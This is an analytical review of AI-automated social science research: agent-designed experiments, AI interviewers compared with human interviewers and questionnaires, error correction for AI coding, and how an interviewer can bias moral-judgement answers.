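*AI-experiments in education* (Cingillioglu, Gal and Prokhorov, 2024) tested what attracts students to a university, using a fully automated online trial with 1,193 participants. A chatbot built on IBM's Watson Assistant assigned participants at random to nine groups. Everyone read the same general description of a university, and eight of the groups also read two invented social media posts praising one feature, such as its reputation or its internships. The chatbot then asked participants how likely they would be to enrol, on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper reports support for only five of its eight hypotheses, but *AI4Research* (2025), a survey of AI in scientific research, describes the trial as having replicated eight classical hypotheses.

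The average was 3.74 in the group that saw no posts and 4.27 in the group that read about the university's reputation. Posts about costs, careers, location and courses also raised the average. Posts about easy admission, familiarity with the city and links with other universities had no statistically significant effect.

The data don't support Cingillioglu and colleagues' strong conclusion that researchers should no longer count these three factors among the influences on students' choices. For links with other universities, the 95% confidence interval ran from a decrease of 0.04 points to an increase of 0.38, so the true effect could be as large as the 0.36 points they found for costs.

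One of the chatbot's quality checks was also questionable. It rejected people for inconsistency if, for example, they had read the posts about reputation and called reputation very important, but said they were very unlikely to enrol. Such a person may have disliked the university for another reason, and rejecting them removes evidence against the hypothesis. The chatbot found only eight inconsistent cases, too few to explain the result. Even if all eight had been in the reputation group and given the lowest score, the group's average would still have been about 4.1. But an automated study that applied such a rule on a large scale could bias its results towards what the researchers expected.

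The trial shows that software can assign participants, question them and screen their answers with little supervision, but not that an AI can design such a study, because the researchers wrote the hypotheses, posts and questions. Participants were also stating their intentions about an imaginary university, and intentions tend to predict behaviour poorly when the option is new to people.

Some automated research has come closer to moral questions but had no human participants. According to *AI4Research*, Manning and colleagues built a system that generates hypotheses about situations such as bail hearings and tests them on language models.

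### What people still did

| | Wehr and colleagues' system | Auto-Psych | AutoCog | University trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses or theories | AI | AI, starting from researchers' theories | AI, starting from researchers' theories | Researchers |
| Type of task | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
| Individual questions | Researchers | AI | AI | Researchers |
| Launch | Researchers, from an AI draft | AI | AI | Researchers |
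| Analysis | AI | AI | AI | Researchers |

People also remained in charge of ethics. An ethics committee had to approve Wehr and colleagues' study, and their system could use only the tasks that the approval covered. The system could have published the study on Prolific by itself, but the researchers checked the settings and launched the study by hand. Two of them monitored participants' messages throughout data collection. Prystawski and colleagues obtained approval from Stanford University, and their software automatically added a consent form to each experiment.

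When an agent writes new questions in every round, an ethics committee can approve the template but won't have seen each experiment. This is acceptable for coin flips, because no sequence of heads and tails is likely to upset anyone. Moral dilemmas can upset people, and the formula for expected information gain doesn't account for distress. If two theories disagreed most about cases of cruelty to children, an agent following the formula would ask about those. A committee could require the researchers to submit every possible case in advance, or to have a person read each set of questions before launch.

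Wehr and colleagues also argue that, under current publishing rules, identifiable human authors must answer for a paper's integrity and for any corrections. They want future policies to distinguish real accountability from a superficial signature. Real accountability requires somebody to check thousands of lines of code that the agents wrote in a few hours. Wehr and colleagues inspected and reran the analyses of their three studies. They warn that agents could also produce studies in bulk and search the data for significant results. Preregistration helps prevent this only if somebody compares the plan with the paper. The automatic checks can miss a discrepancy, as they did with the two thresholds in Study 3's manuscript.

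### Why moral questions are a harder test

Wehr and colleagues' system used tasks that psychologists had already validated, so it didn't have to establish that its questions measured the right thing. Auto-Psych and AutoCog judged theories by how well they predicted people's answers. That works well for studying perceived randomness, because people's answers about which sequence looks more random are fairly direct evidence of what the researchers wanted to know.

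Answers to moral questions can depend on how the questions are worded. If a template describes farm animals in emotional language, more people may call factory farming wrong, and the theory that best predicts the answers will reproduce that bias. The system would have to change the wording to discover the bias, but the researchers may have fixed the wording in advance.

Auto-Psych and AutoCog were tested on simulated participants who followed a known rule, and both often recovered something close to it. A system that passes such a test can find the rule behind a set of answers, but the answers may still not reflect people's moral judgements. Recovery got worse as answers became less consistent. A language model rated how closely AutoCog's theories matched the true rule, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating fell from 0.70 with perfectly consistent answers to 0.53 when coin flips replaced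 three-quarters of them. The reasoning of people who are unsure about a moral question could be similarly hard to recover.

Agents may also favour theories that are common in their training data. AutoCog recovered several unusual strategies within five rounds, but needed 20 to approximate the behaviour of simulated participants who relied on a single expert or went against the majority. Prystawski and colleagues worry that science could become more uniform if the same few models propose all the theories. In research on moral judgement, an agent might explain people's answers with well-known ideas, such as harm and fairness, and be slow to find a principle that few people have written about.

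All three agent systems recruited participants through Prolific, an opt-in platform, and some answers on such platforms may come from AI tools instead of people. Even if every answer is genuine, moral views may differ more between populations than judgements about coin flips do. AutoCog's best theory from its first run also predicted the results of an older study with different participants. A theory of moral judgement would need to pass the same kind of test in several countries, with questions in different words and formats, and with an option for participants to say they have no settled view.

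## Trials of AI interviewers against human interviewers and questionnaires

Researchers have compared AI interviewers with human interviewers, empty text boxes and ordinary questionnaires. The AI interviewers usually collected more text, but few trials tested whether the answers were more accurate, which matters more for a study of values.

### How an AI interviewer works

*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) describes a simple AI interviewer that other researchers can copy. A language model receives a long set of instructions (the system prompt) and the whole conversation so far, then writes the next question. After the participant answers, the program adds the question and answer to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.

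The prompt contains the interview guide, which gives the topic, the exact opening question and a rough limit on the number of questions (around 30 in the template). Under its rules, the interviewer should let participants raise topics themselves, ask about particular events instead of generalities, and find out why people hold their views. It should also ask one question at a time, return to the topic if the conversation drifts, and never suggest possible answers. Geiecke and Jaravel note that models had trouble keeping to one question per message.

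The model can't close the chat, so it is prompted to send a short code when it has covered the guide, when the participant wants to stop, or when the participant writes something legally or ethically problematic. The program then displays a closing message. For interviews about meaning in life, Geiecke and Jaravel added a code for answers that might indicate depression, which ended the chat and displayed links to mental health services.

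Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) spell out neutrality in more detail in *AI Conversational Interviewing*. The longer of their two prompts, for interviews about migration, forbids the interviewer from describing a law as good for the economy while asking what people think of it. The interviewer may say "I understand" but may not praise an answer as "an important thought". Under the same rules, an interviewer could ask "What do you find cruel about factory farming?" only if the participant had already called it cruel. Such instructions don't guarantee that the interviewer won't influence the answers, so researchers have to test for that separately.

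The main advantage of an AI interviewer over a questionnaire is that it can ask follow-up questions, or probes. Wuttke and colleagues' longer prompt instructs the model to consider after each reply whether the answer was complete, whether anything needs clarifying, whether another question would be worthwhile, and whether the model has already asked too many. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) gave their interviewer less freedom by writing the main questions themselves and setting a maximum number of probes for each. One component of the system checked whether the participant had already answered a question, another reworded questions to fit the conversation, and a third wrote the probes. A tight guide like this makes interviews easier to compare, but gives participants fewer chances to raise something the researchers hadn't thought of.

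### AI and human interviewers in the same chat window

Guven and colleagues randomly assigned university students in Copenhagen to an AI interviewer or to one of two human interviewers, who had some training but were not experts. The interviews were about times the students had needed help with their studies. All the interviews used the same guide and chat window, and the students knew whether they were talking to a person. The AI was a small language model running on the researchers' own system. The analysis covers 41 interviews.

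| Average per interview | AI (20 interviews) | Human (21 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Text from the student, in characters | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Seconds to produce a question | 3 | 39 |
| Specificity of answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Students wrote about 65% more text for the AI than for human interviewers, mainly because the AI produced questions much faster. The typical interview took 28 to 29 minutes in both groups. Individual answers to the AI were shorter, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The interview guide's maximum of 44 questions also affected the amount of text, since seven of the 20 AI interviews reached it. The AI might have a smaller advantage in spoken interviews, where human interviewers don't have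 to type.

The researchers detected no difference in specificity, meaning how concrete and detailed the answers were, but with so few interviews they could easily have missed one. The interval for the difference runs from 0.71 points in favor of the human interviewers to 0.36 in favor of the AI. The scoring was also imprecise, as the two coders gave the same score to only 53% of the answers.

The researchers originally randomised 45 students. On the first day the AI repeated questions, and in one interview it wrote long passages unrelated to the topic. They revised the system and discarded all four AI interviews from that day, but kept the four human ones. The results therefore describe only the repaired AI interviewer. Keeping the first day's human interviews also slightly lowered the human interviewers' average specificity score, because those interviews scored 3.21, compared with 3.88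 on later days. If the first day is left out, the data are compatible with a human advantage of up to 0.94 points. Guven and colleagues were running a few interviews a day and caught the fault quickly. A project that runs thousands of interviews unattended could collect a lot of bad data before anyone reads a transcript.

Five of the 20 students in the AI group used a button to skip questions, 22 times in total, while nobody skipped a question from a human interviewer. Guven and colleagues suggest that students may have found it less awkward to refuse a machine, treated the AI interview more like a survey, or grown tired of the repeated probing. In a study of moral judgement, some skipping might be welcome, because people with no settled view may otherwise invent one to be polite.

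Geiecke and Jaravel set a higher standard by comparing their AI interviewer with experts. They first asked trained sociologists to read AI interviews and rate them against what a human expert could have achieved in the same text chat. The sociologists judged the AI comparable to an average expert on every topic. Because that expert was imaginary, they also had sociologists conduct real interviews, face to face and online, and a separate team graded the transcripts alongside those of the AI. The AI's grades approached those of the human experts. Graders can tell from a transcript whether the interviewer asked open questions and followed up on vague answers, but not what the participant left out or made up.

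People who have tried an AI interviewer don't generally prefer it. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 38% of 66 participants leaned towards a human interviewer, 20% leaned towards an AI, and 42% chose the midpoint. All of them had completed an AI interview, so these figures exclude anyone who disliked it enough to quit.

### Conversations compared with questionnaires

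Without an AI interviewer, most studies of values would use a questionnaire, so researchers also need to know what a conversation adds. In Geiecke and Jaravel's study of meaning in life, participants interviewed by an AI wrote 142% more words than those given open text boxes. Sociologists also judged that the interviews gave a deeper understanding of people's views.

Some of this benefit may come from asking any follow-up questions at all, which an ordinary online questionnaire can do, rather than from adapting them to people's answers. Geiecke and Jaravel report that Cuevas and colleagues compared an AI interviewer with a program that asked everyone the same follow-up questions. Participants were more satisfied with the AI, but their answers were no richer.

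In September and October 2025, Wuttke and colleagues had people from two German opt-in panels talk to an AI about migration policy and then answer standard survey questions on the same subject. They randomly assigned 1,039 people to a spoken interview, a typed chat or a choice between the two, but could analyse only 571 of them.

The researchers lost about a quarter of their participants because people had to type in an identification number by hand and the records could not be matched afterwards. Others dropped out, especially people assigned to speak. About 44% of respondents in the voice interviews said they had difficulty answering, compared with 21% in the chat. Of the people who could choose, 72% chose to type. The matching problem is easy to fix, but a voice-only study could still lose people who are uncomfortable talking to a computer, and their views may differ from everyone else's.

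Those who finished rated the interviewer as polite, clear and impartial, and a large majority said the conversation captured their views better than the questionnaire did. Many still said they would prefer a questionnaire next time, especially after a typed interview. Typing seems to have tired people, since their messages became shorter after about ten exchanges. Spoken interviews produced an average of 609 words, compared with 300 for typed ones, but the two versions used different models and interfaces, so the difference is not due to speech alone.

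The interviews did provide information that the rating scales did not capture. On an 11-point scale from making immigration easier to restricting it, supporters of Germany's Social Democrats averaged 5.2 and supporters of the liberal Free Democrats about 6.5. Yet social cohesion accounted for 19% of what the Social Democrats' supporters said about migration and only 9% for the Free Democrats' supporters. Similarly, if two people both call factory farming "somewhat wrong", one might be thinking of animal suffering and the other of river pollution. A researcher who wants to know their values needs their reasons as well as their ratings. Wuttke and colleagues still recommend a standard questionnaire for finding out how many people hold a particular view.

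*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with smaller additions to a survey. In July 2024, researchers at NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, randomly assigned 1,800 US adults from an opt-in panel to three groups. The first group answered a survey without follow-ups. In the second, a chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked the respondent to confirm it. In the third, the chatbot asked for more detail, at most once per question. The survey asked about the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and occupations.

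A chatbot's requests for detail made answers about the country's problems and the economy more specific and more likely to include an explanation, but no more complete or relevant. The added text mostly used words already common in other people's answers, which suggests that it introduced few new ideas. The average survey took six minutes instead of three, and the first request for detail raised the dropout rate by 2 to 3 percentage points. The chatbot asked for more after at least 96% of answers, although many were already good.

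The chatbot ran on a model from the GPT-3 family, already old in 2024, and a current model would probably choose better probes. Probing would still take extra time, so Barari and colleagues recommend using open-ended probes sparingly, on questions that drew vague answers in a pilot.

### AI interviewers on the telephone

A typical AI telephone interviewer is a chain of three programs. The first turns the respondent's speech into text, the second is a language model that decides what to say, and the third turns the model's words into speech. An error in the first affects everything that follows. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites an average error rate of about 11% of words for live transcription, compared with about 5% for the best systems in English. The interviewer can check an answer to a closed question against the list of permitted answers, but it can't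 check an open answer this way. For example, if the system missed the word "don't" in "I don't think it's wrong", it would record the opposite moral judgement.

Lang and Eskenazi (2025), in *Telephone Surveys Meet Conversational AI*, tested an AI telephone interviewer built by their company, 60 Decibels. It contacted 2,739 people in Peru, mostly university students, and 142 of them (about 5%) completed the survey. Lang and Eskenazi concluded that data quality approached human standards for structured questions, but that the AI probed less deeply than human interviewers do. They compared the transcripts with what experienced interviewers typically collect, without randomly assigning anyone to a human interviewer, so the conclusion rests on the judgement of the company selling the service.

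Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) used a better but much smaller sample in *AI Telephone Surveying*. They selected 104 members of a US probability panel who had chosen to take surveys by telephone. In the second of two rounds, 70 people answered the phone. Of these, 29 hung up during the introduction, which disclosed that the caller was an AI, and 30 completed the survey. Some authors work for the company that built the interviewer.

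Of the people who started, 32% finished in the first round and 73% in the second. Between rounds, the company reduced the interviewer's stuttering and long silences, but it also gave some people in the second round a shorter questionnaire. Of those given the long version, 57% finished. The company also corrected a measurement error. In the first round, when people called themselves "liberal" and the options were "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal", the system sometimes recorded "somewhat liberal" without asking. Human interviewers can make the same mistake, but they will make it at different rates. An AI interviewer could make it in every call, which would systematically bias the results.

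Neither trial shows whether an AI and a human interviewer would get the same answers from similar people by telephone. The polling company Gallup has attempted more than half a million AI calls in seven languages, but Marlar and Leon give no comparison of the answers in *Gallup Launches Research on AI Phone Interviewing*. Koca outlines a more direct test in a presentation on the World Bank's website. The test would randomly assign 800 people to a human or AI caller and compare the two groups' answers to each question about confidence in vaccines.

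### When the model changes

Human interviewers vary, but a software update can change an AI interviewer's behavior in every interview overnight, which is faster than a survey company could replace all its human interviewers.

Wuttke and colleagues had developed their prompts with OpenAI's GPT-4o when the company released GPT-5, shortly before their fieldwork. In pre-tests with the new model, the interviewer lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so the researchers went back to GPT-4o for the typed interviews. The pre-tests show that researchers can't assume a prompt will work equally well with a newer and more capable model. They don't show that GPT-5 was a worse interviewer in general, because the prompts had been tuned to GPT-4o.

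A model update halfway through fieldwork would be worse. Suppose the provider updates the model on 1 April, and 55% of people interviewed in March call factory farming wrong, compared with 60% of those interviewed in April. The researchers can't tell whether opinions changed or the updated model asked different follow-up questions. Guven and colleagues warn that commercial providers can update their models without announcement or withdraw them at any time. This is one reason they used a model they could store and run themselves.

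Researchers who use a commercial model can specify a dated version, as Geiecke and Jaravel did, and record it for every interview. If the provider withdraws that version during the study, they can randomly assign participants to the old and new versions for a few days before the switch. The difference between the groups estimates the effect of the change.

### Whether the answers are valid

The length of an answer is weak evidence of its validity. Guven and colleagues acknowledge that a short phrase can convey a lot and that a long answer may just be wordy. Participants' own ratings are also weak evidence. At the end of Geiecke and Jaravel's interviews, the AI interviewer itself asked people how well the conversation had captured their views, and people may be reluctant to disappoint an interviewer who has just thanked them.

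Predicting later behaviour is a stronger test. Chopra and Haaland used an AI to interview people about why they did or didn't invest in the stock market. What people said predicted their choices in a follow-up survey, held eight months later according to Geiecke and Jaravel, or six according to Wuttke and colleagues. The interviews captured something that lasted, but the result doesn't show that they predicted better than a short questionnaire would have. The interview may also have influenced the later choices, since asking people about purchases seems to make them act more consistently with their stated intentions.

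*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a field experiment on real job interviews. Applicants interviewed by an AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer than those interviewed by human recruiters. More of them started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive. The AI's interviews were also more consistent and gathered more information relevant to hiring. An employer eventually finds out who stays and how well they work, so this is a much better test than rating transcripts. But the experiment tests how well an interview identifies suitable workers, and a method could do that well without being good at finding out what people think is right.

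Anthropic's first large project with its interviewing tool, published in December 2025, gives reason to be cautious about self-reports. The tool interviewed 1,250 professionals about how they used AI at work. In the general workforce sample, 65% described their use mainly as collaboration, in which AI assists with a task, and 35% as automation, in which AI does the task for them. Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude showed 47% collaboration and 49% automation.

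The interviews and the records may differ because of social desirability bias, if interviewees wanted to seem in charge of their own work. But the records came from Claude's users in general, so the difference could also reflect who took part. Some people may also use other AI products, or revise Claude's output after the chat ends, which the records would miss. Anthropic could separate these explanations by comparing each participant's interview with their own records, if they agreed. This test wouldn't work for moral judgement, which doesn't leave a record as AI use does.

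### Errors in coding the answers

In large projects an AI usually codes the answers, and its mistakes can bias the result even if every participant was honest.

Suppose researchers want to know what share of participants raised a moral objection to factory farming. The accuracy of the coding depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of real objections that the AI recognises. Specificity, in this statistical sense, is the share of interviews without an objection that the AI correctly leaves unmarked. The share the study reports is then

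observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the objections that the AI finds, and the second counts the interviews it marks by mistake. With a true share of 10%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the study reports

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.09 + 0.045 = 13.5%

In 1,000 interviews, the AI would find 90 of the 100 that contain an objection and wrongly mark 45 of the other 900. A third of the interviews it marked would therefore contain no objection. That share depends on how common the view is.

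| True share | Share the study reports |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 81.5% |

This coder makes rare views look more common and common views look rarer. As with other biases, interviewing more people doesn't help.

To correct the error, researchers can have people code a random subsample of, say, 400 interviews without seeing the AI's codes.

| | AI marks an objection | AI marks none | Total |
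|---|---|---|---|
| People find an objection | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| People find none | 18 | 342 | 360 |
| Total | 54 | 346 | 400 |

The table gives a sensitivity of 36 / 40 = 0.90 and a specificity of 342 / 360 = 0.95. Solving the formula for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%

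A shorter method is to subtract the AI's overstatement in the subsample from its figure for the whole study. In the subsample, the AI marked 13.5% of interviews and people marked 10%, so subtracting the 3.5-point difference also gives 10%. In practice the two methods give slightly different answers, because chance affects which interviews end up in the subsample.

Because of that chance error, the second method's margin of error is about 2.3 points even if the AI has coded a million interviews. The 400 human-coded interviews alone would give a margin of about 2.9 points. For estimating a single percentage, an AI coder this accurate adds little to a few hundred interviews coded by people. AI coding is more useful for sorting and searching a large collection, or when its error rate is much lower.

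The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same for everyone. Suppose 10% of people object in each of two countries, but the AI's sensitivity is 0.90 in one language and 0.70 in the other. The study would report 13.5% and 11.5%, even though the true rates are equal. Researchers who compare groups therefore need a human-coded subsample from each group, and a new one whenever the coding model changes.

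The NORC experiment shows that asking participants to check the codes isn't enough, though it is cheaper. Barari and colleagues had human coders judge 100 answers to each question, then compared their judgments with those of respondents whom the chatbot had asked to confirm its codes.

| Subject of the question | AI codes that respondents confirmed | AI codes that human coders agreed with |
|---|---|---|
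| Whether the economy is doing well | 96% | 91% |
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |
| Reason for view of the economy | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |

Respondents accepted almost everything the chatbot proposed. They rejected all the categories less than 5% of the time, whereas the coders did so for 10% to 40% of answers. Barari and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to acquiescence, the common tendency of survey respondents to say yes. A participant might similarly agree that "it's a bit grim" was a moral objection because agreeing is easier than explaining. Respondents do know what they meant, though, so they may sometimes have been right and the coders wrong.

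Human coders are also an imperfect standard. In Wuttke and colleagues' study, an AI divided the transcripts into about 16,000 passages and labelled them, and two trained researchers checked its work. Agreement was 85% on the topic of a passage and 79% on the type of argument. Because the researchers saw the AI's labels first, they may have accepted some they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

### Data without understanding

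Some qualitative researchers have a more basic objection, that AI interviews yield data without understanding. Better transcription and coding would not answer it. Geiecke and Jaravel quote the sociologists Mario Small and Jessica Calarco, who write that a qualitative researcher "not only collects the data but also produces the data". Interviewers notice what embarrasses people, realise that a question means something different to farmers than to city dwellers, and ask the next person a better one. If one AI conducts a thousand interviews and another sorts them into themes, nobody has learned these things, and the researcher sees only a summary with some quotations.

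Understanding an answer can also depend on tone of voice, which a transcript doesn't record. Someone who says of factory farming "it is what it is" might be ashamed, indifferent or tired of the subject, and a human interviewer could often hear which. The telephone systems that Tirumala and colleagues reviewed convert speech to text before it reaches the language model, so the model has to infer tone from the words. Guven and colleagues accept much of this argument. They say that expert interviewers build trust and adapt to new themes in ways their trial didn't test, and that experts remain the right choice where resources permit.

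Wuttke and colleagues reply that AI interviewing is meant to complement human interviewing and surveys. Human interviewers were not going to conduct hundreds of in-depth interviews for their study, so the realistic alternative was a questionnaire, which provides even less understanding. Large interview projects also already separate the researcher from the participant. Guven and colleagues point out that these projects often employ research assistants with basic training who work from a guide, and the lead researchers then read the transcripts.

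Researchers can also use a survey to check whether they have misread the interviews. Geiecke and Jaravel used AI interviews to trace, step by step, how Americans thought Donald Trump's new policies would affect the country. They then put these chains of reasoning into a closed questionnaire for a separate survey, which confirmed that the reasoning was relevant.

The reply is convincing when researchers want to know which reasons people give and how common those reasons are, provided the researchers read a good number of transcripts themselves. It is weaker when people struggle to put their views into words, as they often do with moral judgements. In that case, a sensible compromise is for the researchers to conduct the first twenty or thirty interviews in person before writing the guide and coding categories for the AI.

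## Whether the AI interviewer changes the answers

An interviewer can influence answers in four ways, and each needs its own test. Suppose an AI interviewer asks a man whether factory farming is wrong, and he says yes, although he had no objection to it that morning.

The respondent may have guessed the researchers hope to hear yes, which is a demand effect. He may think decent people say yes, whoever is asking, which is social desirability bias. He may have agreed with whatever the interviewer put to him, which is acquiescence. Or the conversation may have made him think about the animals for the first time and changed his mind.

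| Reason for his answer | How it would show |
|---|---|
| Demand effect | He says no if the researchers tell him they expect people to defend factory farming |
| Social desirability bias | He says no on an anonymous form |
| Acquiescence | He also agrees with the statement that factory farming is acceptable |
| Opinion change | He still says yes on an anonymous form a month later |

If he really changed his mind, his answer is accurate. It can still mislead researchers about the population, since most people have never had such a conversation.

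### Guessing what the researchers want

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes how far people will go to help a researcher. When an experimenter asked acquaintances for a favour and then told them to do five push-ups, they typically asked "Why?", whereas people who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?" Other volunteers received about 2,000 sheets of random digits to add up, with 224 additions on each sheet, and were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Some volunteers kept going for hours even when a card told them to tear up every sheet they finished.

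These were informal trials with groups of three or four people. Orne concluded that participants try to work out a study's purpose and then behave in a way that supports it. The cues can come from rumours, the recruitment notice, the researcher's manner or the procedure itself. For example, people who take the same test twice with something in between will realise that the researcher expects a change. This is a problem for any study that asks a moral question before and after an AI interview.

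Online questionnaires seem much less vulnerable. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. One experiment tested whether reading an article that stressed free speech made people more willing to allow a white supremacist rally. Knowing the hypothesis made no detectable difference to the results. On Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, a 25-cent bonus for confirming the hypothesis increased some effects, by 14 percentage points in one experiment. The bonus had no detectable effect in samples from a survey company.

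One explanation is that participants weren't paying attention, an objection Sood raises in the blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019). Mummolo and Peterson found that many people couldn't pick the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it, so they could hardly have acted on it. An AI interview demands more attention, because people have to read each question to reply to it. Mummolo and Peterson also point out that demand effects in laboratory experiments come mainly from subtle cues that researchers give participants in person. Questionnaires remove these cues, but an AI interviewer can give similar ones through its replies and its choice of follow-up questions.

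The experiments also measured differences between groups, but a study of values usually reports a level, such as the share of people who call factory farming wrong. Suppose 58% call it wrong after reading one description of a farm and 50% after reading another. If the interviewer's manner added 5 points to both figures, the 8-point difference would be correct but both levels would be too high. Mummolo and Peterson's test wouldn't detect a bias that shifts both groups equally.

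*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested what would happen if a dishonest researcher used strong signals to push the two groups in a comparison in opposite directions. Across four classic experiments and three groups of participants, the signals never eliminated or reversed the effect. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a review, concludes that good design normally deals with the problem. Like the earlier work, both papers are more reassuring about the direction of an experimental effect than about whether the true share is 50% or 58%.

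### Putting bounds on the demand effect

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, developed a method that also works for levels. They deliberately signal which answer they want, in each direction, and measure how far people's answers move. The following example uses invented figures for the factory farming question.

| What the researchers say beforehand | Share who call factory farming wrong |
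|---|---|
| Nothing about their expectations | 58% |
| They expect people to be more critical than usual | 62% |
| They expect people to be less critical than usual | 56% |

The share with no demand effect should then lie between 56% and 62%, so the ordinary result of 58% is at most 2 points too high or 4 points too low. With 1,000 people in each group, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a cautious range would be 53% to 65%.

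The method assumes that people on average go along with the signals instead of defying them, and that the deliberate signals are stronger than any hints already in the interview. De Quidt and colleagues show why the second condition matters with a simple model. A participant's belief about what the researchers want runs from −1 (certainly a low answer) to +1 (certainly a high one). Suppose the interview hints at a high answer and the researchers then signal a low one. If the participant gives the hint a probability h of being informative rather than noise, and the signal a probability s, the belief becomes

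belief = (h − s) / (1 − h × s)

With h = 0.3 and s = 0.6, the belief is −0.3 / 0.82 ≈ −0.37. The participant now thinks the researchers want a low answer, so 56% is a lower bound. With h = 0.8, the belief is 0.2 / 0.52 ≈ +0.38. The participant still thinks the researchers want a high answer, so 56% is still inflated and the true share could be lower.

A long AI interview could well contain strong hints. The interviewer might respond warmly to criticism of farms, or ask about suffering but never about food prices. One sentence at the start may not outweigh twenty minutes of this. Orne also suspected that obvious cues work less well than subtle ones, because people who see what a researcher wants may lean the other way in trying to be honest. De Quidt and colleagues found that people generally complied with explicit signals rather than defying them, but this doesn't show that explicit signals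 are stronger than subtle ones.

They tested the method on about 19,000 people in eleven tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or making a risky investment. The gap between the high and low groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations when the researchers only said what they expected, and 0.6 when they told people "You will do us a favor" if they chose more or less than usual. For a yes/no question with 58% saying yes, the standard deviation is √(0.58 × 0.42) ≈ 0.49, so these gaps correspond to about 6 and 30 percentage points. The gap could be larger for moral opinions, because most of the main tasks involved real money, while giving a pleasing opinion costs people no money.

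No published study seems to have used the method with an AI interviewer. Doing so would be easy, since researchers would only have to add a sentence to the introduction for two randomly chosen groups.

### Agreeing with whatever the interviewer puts

Acquiescence is a particular risk when an AI interviewer summarizes someone's answers and asks whether the summary is correct, much as Barari and colleagues' chatbot asked people to confirm its codes.

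Researchers can measure it by reversing the statement. Suppose they ask a random half of participants whether they agree that factory farming is wrong, and the other half whether they agree that it is acceptable. If 62% agree with the first statement and 46% with the second, the total is 108%. Had everyone taken one side or the other consistently, it would have been 100%. The simplest explanation is that 8% agree with anything. Among the rest, the share who think factory farming wrong is

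(0.62 − 0.08) / 0.92 ≈ 59%

The calculation assumes that everyone else has a view and reports it. People without a settled view need their own answer option, or the researchers will mistake some of their guesses for acquiescence.

### What people tell a computer

AI interviewers may have an advantage over human ones on embarrassing subjects. Tirumala and colleagues cite research going back to the 1990s suggesting that people are more forthcoming in automated surveys than with human interviewers, particularly on sensitive topics. Most respondents in Leybzon and colleagues' telephone survey were at least as comfortable discussing such topics with an AI as with a person. *MimiTalk* (2025), a paper on an AI interviewing system, proposes that AI interviewing may reduce social desirability bias.

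Much of the older evidence, however, concerns forms and recordings, which, unlike language models, don't respond to what people tell them. People may start treating a language model as company. According to Tirumala and colleagues, Rhim and colleagues found that more conversational chatbots got people to disclose more about themselves but also slightly increased social desirability bias. So a friendlier interviewer could get longer, more personal answers that are also slightly more flattering to the person giving them.

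Participants may also be thinking about who will read the transcript. Someone who would tell a machine that he doesn't care about chickens may be less willing to say so if he knows researchers will read his answer. Causal Map, a software company, adds that less pressure to look good doesn't guarantee truthful answers, because some people will give whatever answer they think the algorithm rewards.

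Guven and colleagues acknowledge that the students in their trial may have behaved differently simply because they knew whether their interviewer was a human or an AI. This hardly matters for choosing between the two methods, because an honest study would tell people anyway. But anyone trying to improve the AI interviewer should expect the effect to remain, since better questions won't change what people know about who is asking them.

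Researchers who ask about drug use or unpaid taxes usually assume that a method which gets more admissions is more accurate. They can't apply that rule to moral judgements, because people differ in which answer they would be embarrassed to give. Among animal lovers, the embarrassing answer is that factory farming is fine, while among chicken farmers it may be that factory farming is wrong. If an AI interviewer and a human interviewer get different answers, researchers need to know what each participant would find embarrassing before they can tell which answers are more candid.

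### When the interviewer's maker is also the subject

Participants who tell Anthropic's interviewer that they dislike AI are talking to an AI run by a company that sells AI. Some may soften their criticism out of politeness, and others may exaggerate it because they finally have a chance to complain to an AI company. These biases could partly cancel out in the average and still leave both groups' interviews misleading.

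There is little direct evidence on the size of this effect. De Quidt and colleagues allow in their model that people may be more or less eager to please a firm than a researcher, but they don't measure the difference. Mummolo and Peterson cite an experiment by White and colleagues in which changing the researcher's apparent race and gender had no discernible effect on the results. But that experiment didn't ask participants to judge the researcher's own product.

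A company could find out by working with a university and randomly varying both the introduction and the model. Suppose the question is whether AI companies treat writers wrongly when they train models on books without permission. The figures below are invented.

| | Introduction names the company | Introduction names the university |
|---|---|---|
| The company's model asks | 40% say yes | 46% say yes |
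| Another company's model asks | 42% say yes | 48% say yes |

Here the result shifts by 6 points when the introduction changes and by 2 when the model changes. Both introductions would be truthful because the two organisations run the study together, but each participant should learn about the other partner at the end.

### Changes of mind during the interview

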